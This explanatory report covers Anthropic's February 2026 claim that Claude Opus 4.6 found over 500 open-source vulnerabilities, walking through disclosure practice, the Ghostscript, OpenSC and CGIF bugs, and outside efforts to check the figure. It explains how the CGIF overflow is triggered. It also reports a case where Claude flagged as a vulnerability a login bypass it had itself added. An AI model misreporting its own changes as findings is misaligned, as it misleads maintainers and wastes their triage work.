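# How Anthropic disclosed the 500-plus open-source vulnerabilities found by Claude Opus 4.6

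## Vulnerability disclosure and the February 2026 announcement

On 5 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and announced that it had already found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner would not allow, such as leak data or run an attacker's commands. Anyone may read and reuse the code of open-source software, and much business and public infrastructure runs on it. Anthropic had begun reporting the flaws privately to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who look after each project and decide what goes into it.

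Finding a vulnerability makes computers safer only after someone confirms it, fixes the code, releases a new version and persuades users to install it. People other than the finder are responsible for most of that work.

### From private report to installed fix

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual convention, the finder tells the maintainer privately and tells the public only once a fix exists or an agreed date has passed. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, assigns each step to a role. The finder discovers the flaw, and the reporter, often the same person, reports it. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against other work and writes the fix. A coordinator can help when several parties have to act together, and "deployers", who run the software, install the fix.

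Open-source maintainers have a vendor's duties, usually without a vendor's staff. *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software*, from an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says that groups of one or two people develop most open-source code. There is no guarantee that these groups will offer security support.

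The report goes to a private email address or a private inbox on the code-hosting site GitHub, because anyone who read it in public could attack the software before a fix existed. A good report lets the maintainer reproduce the problem. It lists the affected versions and the faulty lines of code, and includes a proof of concept (an input that triggers the flaw) and preferably a suggested patch.

The maintainer then triages the report by reproducing the flaw, deciding whether it is real and new, and rating how serious it is. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends that maintainers acknowledge a report within a day or two and then decide whether it describes a vulnerability. If the program is working as intended, or has an ordinary bug that does not compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anybody's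 data, the maintainer explains the decision and closes the security report.

If the flaw is real, the reporter and the maintainer agree on how long to keep it secret. The maintainer writes and tests the fix privately, because an attacker who watches a project's public tests could work out what the patch is for. This means fewer people review the change. OpenSSF also warns that GitHub's private workspaces lack access to a project's automated testing systems, so the maintainer has to run the tests locally.

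The maintainer or the reporter also requests a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. This can take one to three days, according to GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*. On the chosen day, the maintainer releases the corrected version with an advisory, a notice of which versions are affected and what users should do. An advisory published on GitHub gets its own identifier (a GHSA number) and can set off automatic alerts to developers whose programs depend on the faulty code.

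Users still have to install the new version. Until they do, they are arguably worse off than before, because the patch "provides a roadmap to the bug", as Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. During the "patch gap" they write about, when a fix exists but many systems lack it, attackers can still use the flaw against a large number of machines.

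Nothing in this sequence compels a maintainer to act, so reporters set deadlines. The best-known deadline comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that hunts for zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. For over a decade its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. The researchers also saw growing evidence that attackers were independently finding many of the same flaws, so withholding them from the public did not keep users safe.

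Project Zero now gives developers 90 days to fix a vulnerability. If they release a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. If they don't, the team publishes on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the developer has committed to a release date. In July 2025 the team counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under this rule. It had published 95 of them without a patch, and reported that 95.5% were fixed under deadline. The count includes both large software companies and open-source projects, so it is weak evidence of whether a project run by two volunteers could meet the deadline.

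Publishing an unfixed flaw could help attackers, but Google Project Zero argues that the risk is limited because one of its reports usually covers a single link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find a substitute for that link. The argument also depends on unfixed cases staying rare. Other groups choose shorter periods. OpenSSF lists 45 days for CERT/CC and a maximum of 14 days for the mailing list through which Linux distributions share warnings. OpenSSF encourages both sides to treat these periods as negotiable.

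### How Anthropic found and checked the flaws

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described the method used by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in a post of 5 February 2026, *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days*. The team had tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It placed the model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with the latest versions of open-source projects. The machine also had ordinary utilities, Python, debuggers and fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail.

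The researchers gave Claude no special instructions for these tools and built no software to steer it, because they wanted to measure what the model could do as shipped. The team's head, Logan Graham, similarly told the press that the researchers set the goal and the model chose its own methods (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*).

Nicholas Carlini, the post's first author, gave more detail that March in a podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026). Most of the 500 came from projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers against open-source code. Engineers had already written test harnesses for each project, which are small programs that pass generated input to a chosen part of the code. Carlini's team used Claude instead of the fuzzer and ran it about 20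 times at each of these entry points. At some entry points, only two runs in 20 found a bug.

Carlini picked these projects so that nobody could dismiss the results as flaws in untested code. The choice slightly qualifies the "out-of-the-box" description because, although nobody had built tooling for Claude, it used entry points that fuzzing engineers had spent years preparing.

The team looked for memory corruption bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. These bugs often crash the program. When they do not, AddressSanitizer, a tool that adds memory checks when a program is compiled, can often catch them. By contrast, a logic error, such as a login page that admits the wrong person, leaves the program running normally, so somebody has to judge whether the behaviour is wrong.

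To check for a bug, Carlini ran an input file that Claude had produced on a separate copy of the program in another virtual machine. If that copy failed in the same kind of way, there was a bug, regardless of what Claude had written about it.

A crash does not necessarily indicate a high-severity vulnerability. Some crashes came from a harmless kind of bad read that only stops the program. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that others occurred in the test harness and could never occur in the real software. With certain JavaScript harnesses, Claude's input repeatedly broke out of the harness and crashed the program around it, which looked like a flaw in the JavaScript engine but was not.

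Carlini and colleagues then had Claude criticise the remaining crashes, remove duplicates and rank them again by importance. In the first round, Anthropic's own security researchers validated every vulnerability and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help with validation and patching, and began working on ways to automate the patches.

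Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* that each of the 500-plus vulnerabilities had passed a check by either a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher. This was the first press report, and Anthropic had given Axios the news in advance. Neither account explains what the checks involved, such as whether the reviewer confirmed that an attacker could reach the flaw in normal use.

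Carlini's later work with Opus 4.6 suggests how useful the crash test was. He moved on to content management systems, the programs behind many websites, where a serious flaw doesn't necessarily cause a crash. He had a second instance of the model try to reproduce each report on a clean copy of the software. The most common failure began when Claude added debugging code early in a session that let it skip the login. Much later, after the session record had been condensed several times, Claude found this code and reported it as a vulnerability. The second instance, working from the clean copy, rejected these reports, and Carlini reviewed the remaining high-severity ones himself before sending any.

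### Why validation mattered to maintainers

Carlini and colleagues said they checked their findings so heavily because bugs hallucinated by language models were placing a growing and undue burden on open-source developers.

On 31 January 2026, five days before Anthropic's announcement, the curl project ended its bug bounty in response to bad reports. Curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over networks, and since April 2019 its bounty had paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced the closure on 26 January in a blog post, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). He described the decision as "an attempt to reduce the *terror reporting*".

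A mistaken report makes more work for the maintainer than for the person who submits it. A language model can write a convincing report in moments, complete with technical vocabulary and a severity score. The maintainer has to read the code, try to reproduce the failure and often write back with questions before discovering that the flaw doesn't exist, which is the same triage a real flaw would need. The hosts of Security Cryptography Whatever, who cited curl as a notable example, told Carlini that a complete and well-formatted report used to be a fair sign of a serious reporter but no longer is. Bounties make the problem worse because reporters can be paid for an occasional valid report without being penalized for invalid ones.

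A crash that a maintainer can reproduce changes that calculation, because the maintainer no longer has to rely on the reporter's word. A hand-written patch also does some of the repair work. The maintainer still has to make sure that the patch breaks nothing users rely on, which can easily be more work than finding the bug. Carlini agreed with the podcast's hosts that fixing a bug is harder than finding one.

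Human review also slowed Anthropic down. "I don't want to be the person generating AI slop," Carlini said in the interview. For this reason, he held back several hundred unvalidated crashes in the Linux kernel, as he explains in a passage in Michael Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. That work was separate from the February findings, but it suggests that by the spring of 2026 there were too few people able to check what the model produced.

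### What Anthropic claimed and what it left out

The claim was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had "found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities". They had begun reporting them, their first patches were being merged, and they were working with maintainers on the others. The figure of 500 therefore counts findings that passed Anthropic's own checks, not reports sent or vulnerabilities fixed, and a maintainer could still reject a finding or rate it less severe.

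Two weeks later, on 20 February, Anthropic's product announcement *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) said the company was still "working through triage and responsible disclosure with maintainers". The announcement also described the 500 vulnerabilities as having gone undetected for decades, whereas the original post had said this of *some* of them.

Anthropic did not publish a list of the February findings, the number of projects affected, or the number of flaws it had already reported. It also gave no false-alarm rate, so readers could not tell how many crashes its reviewers had discarded for each one they kept, or how many reports maintainers had rejected. In the post, it called the flaws "high-severity" without naming the scale it used.

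Coordinated disclosure explains why Anthropic did not list the vulnerabilities, since naming an unpatched flaw, or even the file that contains it, would help an attacker. It does not explain well why Anthropic left out totals, such as how many reports it had sent and to how many projects. Those numbers would be almost useless to an attacker, but maintainers and outside researchers could have used them to judge the claim and estimate how much work was coming. Anthropic warned in the post that 90-day disclosure windows might not remain workable given the speed and volume of AI-found bugs, but it proposed no replacement.

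Anthropic's February 2026 announcement named three bugs. They were in Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files; OpenSC, which handles smart cards; and CGIF, a library for GIF images. Maintainers had already patched all three, so Anthropic could describe them openly.

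## Three published bugs, from report to fix

Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF are written in C, which leaves it to programmers to make sure that data fits into the buffer, the memory they set aside for it. A program that writes past the end of a buffer overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. Often this crashes it, but an attacker who controls the extra data can sometimes take over the program.

Each of the three bugs came from an assumption that was nearly always true. In February, Carlini and colleagues credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding all three, but Anthropic later credited a different model with finding the CGIF bug.

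### Ghostscript and the incomplete fix

Claude first fuzzed Ghostscript and then read through its code, but found nothing of note. It then turned to the project's Git history, which records every change to the code along with the programmers' notes, and quickly found an earlier change that had fixed a security problem.

Claude worked out what the change did and looked for other places in Ghostscript that called the same function. It found one that the earlier fix had left unprotected. The Hacker News, a security news site, described the flaw as a missing bounds check, meaning that the program didn't test whether it was staying inside a buffer. Claude confirmed its reasoning by building a file that made Ghostscript crash.

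Security researchers have long looked for variants of known bugs, as David Chisnall noted in *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*, a social-media thread that the user dangoodin started about the February findings. Chisnall wrote that a tool called Coccinelle can already search a program for code that resembles a known mistake, and that the OpenBSD operating system project expects anyone who finds a security bug to look for similar ones. But few projects use such tools, and searching by hand takes so much work that almost nobody does it. On this view, Claude reduced the effort needed to do something researchers already knew was worth doing.

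The fix is commit 4e392a8 in Ghostscript's public code (a commit is a single recorded change). Malcolm (2026) tracked it down in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a message sent on 20 February to oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software. The commit refers to Ghostscript bug report 709080, which the project was still keeping private on that date.

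Anthropic's published evidence for the Ghostscript bug shows only a crash. A crash matters in a program that opens files from strangers, but this one doesn't establish whether an attacker could have done anything worse.

### OpenSC and the unchecked strings

OpenSC lets computers work with smart cards, the chip cards that many organisations use for identification and signing in. Fuzzing and reading the code failed here too, so Claude searched for calls to functions that often cause trouble. The Hacker News names two of them, `strrchr` and `strcat`. Claude found a place where the code called `strcat` several times in a row.

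`strcat` adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that there is room. C marks the end of a piece of text with an extra byte, so a ten-byte buffer holds at most nine characters. If the buffer already contains the five letters of "smart" and `strcat` adds the six letters of "reader", the result needs 12 bytes, and the last two are written past the end of the buffer. The programmer has to make sure beforehand that the combined text will fit, and Claude concluded that OpenSC's code did not guarantee this.

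Carlini and colleagues found that existing fuzzers had rarely run this line, because the program reaches it only when many conditions hold, whereas Claude could judge the line by reading it.

Even so, `strcat` is so notorious that another user in the thread thought existing scanners should have caught the bug. Scanners may well have flagged the line. They can easily list every use of `strcat`, but many are harmless, and it is harder to tell which ones can overflow.

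OpenSC's developers fixed the code in commit 9ab1daf, part of pull request 3554 (a proposed change that a project can discuss and accept). They replaced `strcat` with `strlcat`, which takes the buffer's size into account and cuts off any text that doesn't fit. This prevents an overflow whether or not an attacker could have caused one.

The text of the pull request is the closest any of the three projects came to a public comment. The developer proposed replacing `strcat` with the "safe" `strlcat`, writing, "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs." Static analysis tools scan code without running it.

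Schwartz (2026) quoted this text in *Re*, a mailing-list reply to Malcolm, and took it to mean that the developers were fed up with "security report harassment". Schwartz thought they had made a change they considered pointless, hoping it would stop the reports from automated tools.

That is Schwartz's interpretation, and the developers did not say it. The quotation marks around "safe" suggest some scepticism, and the developer does not acknowledge a vulnerability in the quoted text. But maintainers sometimes describe a security fix blandly to avoid alerting attackers before users have the new version, so the wording is weak evidence of what OpenSC's developers thought of the report.

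A user called reverseics raised a more direct objection in dangoodin's thread after analysing one of the three bugs. It appears to be the OpenSC bug, since the description mentions "unsafe" functions. The user wrote that the code did use such functions, but that there was no apparent way to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues offer little evidence to counter this, as they describe working proofs of concept for Ghostscript and CGIF but only Claude's diagnosis for OpenSC.

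OSV's *CVE-2025-66215* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives some idea of how serious an overflow in OpenSC can be. It covers a different buffer overflow in the program, with a severity score of 3.8 out of 10, or "low". To exploit it, an attacker would need physical access to the computer while someone was using a smart card.

Anthropic later reported another overflow in OpenSC and credits its discovery to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it announced in April 2026. The program copied data of any length into a 32-byte buffer. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc*, Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer all rated the bug's severity low.

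Both examples show that a buffer overflow in OpenSC isn't automatically a high-severity vulnerability, and Carlini and colleagues did not explain why the `strcat` bug was one. The examples don't show that the bug was minor, since an attacker would reach each flaw differently.

### CGIF and the missing codes

CGIF is a small library for creating GIF images and animations with up to 256 colours. GIF compresses pictures with a method called LZW, which replaces runs of pixels with codes.

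The encoder, the part of the program that does the compressing, keeps a table of the runs it has read. The table starts with one code for each colour. The encoder reads pixels until it has a run that is not in the table. It then outputs the code for the longest part that was already there, adds the new run to the table, and carries on from there. The table therefore grows by about one entry for each code output.

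The table can hold at most 4,096 entries. When it is full, GIF encoders usually output a special "clear code", empty the table and start again, according to the documentation for *flexiGIF*, a GIF compression tool. But the GIF specification, which Project Nayuki reproduces, also allows an encoder to keep using a full table indefinitely. CGIF clears its table each time it fills.

Before compressing a picture, CGIF reserved a buffer with room for one clear code at the beginning, one code for each pixel and one code to mark the end. This left no room for the clear codes that CGIF outputs during compression, though the size seemed generous because one code often stands for several pixels.

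In a picture with 8-bit colour, the 256 possible colours each take up a code, and the clear code and end code take up two more. That leaves 4,096 − 258 = 3,838 table entries for new runs. If a million-pixel picture hardly compresses, nearly every pixel needs its own code, and the table fills about 1,000,000 ÷ 3,838 ≈ 260 times.

- Room that CGIF reserved: 1 + 1,000,000 + 1 = 1,000,002 codes
- Codes that CGIF could output: 1 + 1,000,000 + 260 + 1 = 1,000,262 codes

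The last 260 codes would land outside the buffer.

This is close to the worst case. Any run of pixels that CGIF replaces with a single code frees space, so the buffer overflows only if compression saves fewer codes than the clear codes add. Even random noise would normally fit. There are 65,536 possible pairs of colours, and the table holds about 1,900 of them on average, so roughly 3% of the pairs in a random picture will match an existing entry. That saves more than 100 codes for each clear code.

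A fuzzer that feeds the library random pictures is therefore unlikely to trigger the bug. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that a fuzzer that tracks which parts of a program it has tested could also run every line of CGIF, and take every branch, without triggering the overflow, because the bug depends on a very specific sequence of operations. They were less surprised that Claude had found the flaw than that it could construct an input to prove it, which required understanding how LZW works.

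They summarised the mistake as an assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. Anthropic later gave a more precise account on the bug's page, or card, in its public ledger of findings. According to the card, *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), the buffer has to hold one initial clear code, one data code per pixel, N clear codes for resets and one termination code, but the size calculation omitted the term for the N resets. In the example above, N is 260. Anthropic's wording implies that the fix added this term. The card links to CGIF's pull request 84, and Malcolm identified the fix as commit 07052fe.

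To exploit the flaw, an attacker would need some control over the pixels that CGIF compresses, for example by uploading a picture to a website that converts it to a GIF. The card lists the severity as "high", but that is Claude's own rating. The spaces for ratings by an outside security firm and by the maintainer are empty.

### Conflicting records of the CGIF discovery

In the February post, Carlini and colleagues presented the CGIF bug as one that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. But on the card, which Anthropic made public on 20 July 2026, the company credits Claude Mythos Preview with the discovery. The two accounts clearly concern the same flaw, since they describe the same mistake in the same library.

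The card's data also gives the date of discovery as 18 December 2025, and the same date is in the card's title, a file path that contains "cgif_fuzzer" and "20251218". That date is seven weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and more than three months before it announced Mythos Preview. In the card's acknowledgement, Anthropic credits only "Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant", without specifying a model. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy.

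The accounts also differ on the evidence for the CGIF bug. Carlini and colleagues singled it out because Claude had produced a proof of concept for it. On the card, Anthropic says the bug was found by static analysis and "not yet dynamically reproduced", meaning nobody had made the program fail by running it. The card includes no input that triggers the flaw.

These conflicts don't cast doubt on the bug itself, because anyone can check the arithmetic and CGIF's developers changed the code. But they do affect counts of findings by model. This bug would count toward Opus 4.6 based on the February post, but toward Mythos Preview based on the ledger. Anthropic never listed the February findings, so outsiders can't check how many others have the same problem.

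### From a fix to a release

Anthropic sent the CGIF report on 19 January 2026, and its card gives the same date for the patch. The card also dates the maintainer's acknowledgement to 8 May, almost four months after the fix, so the dates are probably not a full record of the exchange. For OpenSC and Ghostscript, Carlini and colleagues wrote only that the maintainers had patched the bugs by 5 February.

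Fifteen days later, Malcolm checked whether users could get the fixes. CGIF's fix was in version 0.5.1. The latest versions of OpenSC (0.26.1, January 2025) and Ghostscript (10.06.0, September 2025) came out before their fixes were made.

| Project | Fix in the public code | First stable release after the fix | Wait after the 5 February announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGIF | 19 January 2026 | 0.5.1, by early February 2026 | Little or none |
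| OpenSC | By 5 February 2026 | 0.27.1, announced 31 March 2026 | About 54 days |
| Ghostscript | By 5 February 2026 | 10.07.0, between 20 February and 30 March 2026 | 15 to 53 days |

Jelen (2026), who announces OpenSC's releases, offered two test versions of 0.27.0, on 24 February and 13 March, and announced 0.27.1 on 31 March. In that announcement, Jelen wrote that the developers had "fixed several potentially security relevant issues" and asked users to update, but did not mention `strcat`.

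Ghostscript's release is harder to date. Chainguard's *CGA-2hpf-c8pr-4pc6* (2026), a security record from a company that packages open-source software, refers to version 10.07.0 and was last changed on 30 March, so the version must have been out by then. Neither project appears to have named the fix in its release notes, but a new release would normally include a change that was already in the public code.

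Malcolm also found no CVE record for any of the three bugs, and none seems to have appeared since. The only CVE that releasealert.dev's *dloebl/cgif* lists for CGIF is for an unrelated integer overflow in versions up to 0.5.2, which OSV's *CVE-2026-4985* (2026) rates as medium. Anthropic's CGIF card links to the pull request under the heading "Advisory".

Malcolm did not know whether the missing CVEs meant that the maintainers disagreed about the bugs' significance, and wondered whether the rest of the 500 lacked them too. Disagreement is possible, since OpenSC's other flaws have CVEs even when their severity is low, and Ghostscript (2025) listed four CVEs in the notes for version 10.06.0. But either the reporter or the maintainer can request a CVE, so each may have left it to the other, or nobody may have thought it worth the trouble.

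The lack of a CVE has practical consequences, because most people get OpenSC from a Linux distribution or another project that packages it, and the people who prepare those packages use CVEs to decide what is urgent. Their schedules vary widely:

- Fedora had packages of OpenSC 0.27.1 ready by 9 April, nine days after the announcement, according to Red Hat Bugzilla's *opensc-0.27.1 is available* (2026). Jelen was responsible for that update too.
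- Buildroot, a tool for building small Linux systems, adopted the new version in one of its maintained branches on 12 May. Perale (2026), in *package/opensc*, called it a "security bump" and justified it with a list of CVEs.
- Debian's stable version still had OpenSC 0.26.1 after 0.27.1 had reached its development version. Debian's *CVE-2025-49010*, a page about another OpenSC flaw, shows that its security team had looked at that flaw and judged it too minor for a special update.

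Debian's team could make that decision because the flaw had a number and a description. For the `strcat` bug, they would have had to notice the commit, or read Anthropic's post and work out which change it referred to, as Malcolm did.

### Publishing before users can update

Carlini and colleagues described the three bugs as "now patched by maintainers". For OpenSC and Ghostscript, maintainers had patched the source code, but no version that ordinary users could install included the fixes. Until one did, users could protect themselves only by building the programs from the latest code or by using a distribution that had copied the fixes into its own packages.

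There is a reasonable case for publishing anyway. Once a project has committed a fix to public code, attackers can already study it, and defenders can at least learn from an announcement that the fix matters. Waiting for a release can also take a long time, as OpenSC had gone more than a year without one.

But a commit is much easier to overlook than a blog post about a new AI model. OpenSC receives many small changes, and this one would have looked like a developer tidying up an old function. Carlini and colleagues publicly identified the bug it fixed as a high-severity vulnerability and reproduced the faulty code. While the Ghostscript project was still keeping its own bug report private, they described how Claude had found that bug.

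They don't say whether the maintainers agreed to the timing. The maintainers of CGIF and Ghostscript don't appear to have commented publicly on the bugs.

The harm from publishing early depends on how serious the bugs were. If an attacker could only crash Ghostscript and could not exploit OpenSC at all, early publication did little harm, but the bugs were poor examples of high-severity vulnerabilities. If they were high-severity, users spent weeks exposed to flaws that Anthropic had publicised. Waiting 30 days after the release, as Google Project Zero does, would have avoided the problem in either case.

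Anthropic waited much longer to publish a later set of Ghostscript bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits checked six findings, which Anthropic credits to Mythos Preview, and sent them to the project with proposed patches on 5 April 2026. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QA1CT79B · ghostscript* dates the patch to 21 May and publication to 17 August, 88 days later.

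## What outsiders could confirm about the 500

Outsiders could examine the Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF bugs because Anthropic had named them. For the rest of the February findings, they could only search public records such as CVE numbers, advisories and commits. Several people tried this between February and April 2026 and found good evidence that Claude was discovering real vulnerabilities, but no way to check the total.

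### Requests for evidence

Programmers started asking for evidence on the day of the announcement. In *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, one user thought Anthropic might have cherry-picked its examples and asked for a full list of CVEs and severity scores. Another would have been more impressed by five to ten bugs described in full, including how each project had responded, and a third called the announcement an ad.

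Carlini and colleagues chose the three bugs to show what language models can do that other tools can't. The three bugs are therefore a poor guide to the other findings, which may be duller, less serious or both.

Around mid-February, the journalist Dan Goodin asked whether anyone had confirmed that the flaws were high-severity and previously unknown. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, replied that CVE numbers and links to the fixes would help, since Anthropic's post contained nothing that let readers locate the bugs. Another user then found the likely commits for Ghostscript and OpenSC, along with several recent changes to CGIF's compression code. Anthropic could have supplied those links, but they would also have helped attackers before users could update.

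A user called mweiss asked for the false-alarm rate, wanting to know whether Claude had flagged 500, 5,000 or five million possible bugs to get these 500. The answer affects both how much work the 500 took and how far to trust them. Suppose Anthropic's reviewers passed every genuine bug but wrongly passed one bad finding in 20. If they kept 500 findings out of 600, about five of the 500 would be wrong. If they kept 500 out of 5,000, about 237 would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but without the real ones nobody could tell which case was closer. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made the same complaint about Mythos Preview.

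### Azari's count of fixes

In late February Guy Azari, a former security researcher at Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, told the technology news site The Register that only two or three of the 500 vulnerabilities had fixes and that none had a CVE. Slashdot's *AI Can Find Hundreds of Software Bugs* (2026) includes his statement in its summary of The Register's article dated 26 February.

Slashdot does not explain how Azari counted. The numbers match what outsiders could see. Anthropic had named three bugs and described all three as patched, and Malcolm had found no CVEs for them. To count every fix, Azari would have needed a list of the 500, which Anthropic had not published. Unless he had private information from Anthropic or the maintainers, "two or three" includes only the fixes that outsiders could identify, and the true number could have been higher.

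Azari gave the figure while arguing that finding bugs had never been the bottleneck. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security firm Socket, made a similar point in the same article. He said discovery was becoming much cheaper, but people still had to do the slow work of validating findings, coordinating with maintainers and writing patches that suit a project's design.

A later statement from Anthropic supports this argument. When it announced Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic said that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. That figure doesn't cover the February findings, but it makes a low number of fixes three weeks after their announcement unsurprising, and therefore weak evidence that the bugs weren't real.

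### VulnCheck's search of CVE records

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck made a more systematic search in April. He wanted to know what had come out of Project Glasswing, the bug-finding programme that Anthropic launched with Mythos Preview on 7 April. But he searched the whole CVE database for the word "Anthropic", so his search could also pick up findings from February.

He found 75 records. Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as its programming assistant Claude Code, or in software that connects to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them.

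| Product | CVEs | Published in 2026 | Credit | Scores of 7.0 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (web browser) | 28 | 22 on 24 February, 6 on 24 March | Seven researchers "using Claude from Anthropic" | 27 |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | 9 | 9 and 10 April | Eight to the security firm Calif.io with Claude and Anthropic, one to Carlini | 6 |
| NGINX Plus (web server) | 1 | 24 March | Calif.io with Claude and Anthropic | 1 |
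| FreeBSD (operating system) | 1 | 26 March | Carlini using Claude | 1 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 1 | 7 April | Two researchers at the security firm Aisle, one at Anthropic | 1 |

None of the 40 records is for Ghostscript, OpenSC or CGIF. Garrity's search therefore missed every February finding that Anthropic had named, even though maintainers had fixed all three.

The most obvious reason is that a project can fix a bug without requesting a CVE. Even when a CVE record exists, it may credit no one, or name a researcher but not the employer. Many organisations issue CVEs, and each fills in the credits its own way, so VulnCheck warned that attribution is incomplete and sometimes inconsistent. Public records also leave out flaws that are still private.

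Searching by credit can also return bugs that were not among the February findings. The FreeBSD credit mentions only "Claude", but VulnCheck notes that Anthropic attributes the discovery to Mythos Preview. Calif.io found its bugs through a separate programme, the Month of AI-Discovered Bugs. The search misses some February findings and includes later ones, so 40 is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of February findings with CVEs.

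The 22 Firefox records from 24 February are the hardest to link to the 500 or rule out. They came out two days before Slashdot summarized Azari's statement that none of the 500 had a CVE. If those bugs were among the 500, the statement was already out of date. But Carlini and colleagues did not mention Firefox in their February post, so outsiders could not tell whether the bugs were included.

Garrity has kept his list in a public repository since April, according to The Next Web. One of the first additions was a flaw in Bouncy Castle, a cryptography library, which Carlini had found using Claude.

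### What the missing CVEs show

Sceptics argue that most of the 500 were not serious vulnerabilities, because serious vulnerabilities get CVEs and almost none of the 500 seemed to have one.

The shortage of public CVEs in February couldn't show whether the 500 were excellent or worthless, because there would have been few by then in either case. A CVE record usually becomes public when the fix does, or when the disclosure window closes, and Anthropic had only begun sending reports. Even if it had sent every report on 5 February with a 90-day window, the last deadline would have been 6 May. A shortage in the summer would have been more informative.

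Serious vulnerabilities usually get CVEs, but not always. On 22 May, Anthropic counted 97 patched vulnerabilities, mostly from its later work with Mythos Preview. Of these, 88 had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory, and about 9% had neither. Given that rate, it is odd that none of the three bugs Anthropic had chosen as examples in February had a CVE. If Schwartz was right about OpenSC's developers, they saw no vulnerability that needed a CVE.

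Even a CVE would not have settled how severe a bug was, since many records have no independent rating. In 2025 the National Vulnerability Database, a US government service that adds severity scores and other details to CVE records, had a backlog of about 30,000 entries. According to Slashdot, nearly two-thirds of reported open-source vulnerabilities had no score from the database.

The missing CVEs did little to discredit Anthropic's claim, since its duty of confidentiality could explain their absence. But outsiders would have seen the same lack of records if half of the 500 had been mistakes, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of its own checks.

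Anthropic could have given outsiders more evidence without exposing any users. For instance, it could have let an independent reviewer examine 30 randomly chosen findings and publish only the results. If a tenth of the 500 were bad, there would be only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that all 30 would hold up. Outside researchers did help Anthropic validate the February findings, but Anthropic did not name them or publish their results. It later began publishing hash commitments, which it explains on its disclosure dashboard. These cryptographic fingerprints let readers check that Anthropic has not altered a finding since recording it, but not that the finding is correct.

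### Ptacek's reply to the doubters

Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, thought it was a mistake to dismiss the claim as advertising. In a reply quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) on 8 February, Ptacek advised readers, "do not bet against LLMs on this," and wrote that the vulnerability researchers he talked to did not think the claim was a joke.

His main argument was that language models are unusually well suited to looking for vulnerabilities. The same kinds of mistake recur across programs, and decades of published bugs give a model plenty of patterns to learn from. The model can also search by trial and error, running the program to test each guess. Carlini's crash test worked this way. Many other programming tasks lack such a clear signal, because somebody has to judge whether the result is good.

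He also thought that AI companies had little reason to fake the results, because they have enormous amounts of money and can buy real vulnerability research. In the Hacker News discussion, he vouched for Carlini, noting that Carlini had written much of Microcorruption, a game in which players learn to break into simulated devices. Another commenter was not persuaded by such credentials and wrote that many people had "burned their credibility" for AI money.

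The argument from money is the weakest part of his case. It makes fabrication unlikely, but a company can find hundreds of real bugs and still be generous in rating their severity. Carlini's reputation is better evidence, because he had something to lose if maintainers complained that his reports were false. Neither point helps establish whether the right number was 500 or 300.

Ptacek was right that Claude could find real vulnerabilities. By April, the organisations behind Firefox, FreeBSD, wolfSSL and other projects had published CVEs for bugs that researchers found with Claude.

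He developed the argument on 30 March in an essay, *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). He accepted that open-source developers had been right to complain about false reports over the previous 18 months, but wrote, "The new models find real stuff." He expected projects to face a steady supply of verified, serious flaws, and doubted they could keep up. In a passage Willison quoted on 3 April, he predicted that much important vulnerability research would soon consist of pointing an AI agent at some code and telling it to find zero-days.

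### Real, new, high-severity and reported

Anthropic's claim combined several things that need different evidence. A real bug may already be known or may be minor, and a finder can confirm a serious bug before telling the maintainer.

The best-supported part of the claim is that the bugs were real. Maintainers changed their code for all three named bugs, and Anthropic's crash test would have exposed many false findings before anyone reviewed them. Still, outsiders could not repeat the test on a bug they couldn't identify, and checking even a published bug was slow. The user reverseics, who had found no way to exploit one of the three, declined to assess another, explaining in dangoodin's thread that it would take too long to work out whether it was real or hallucinated.

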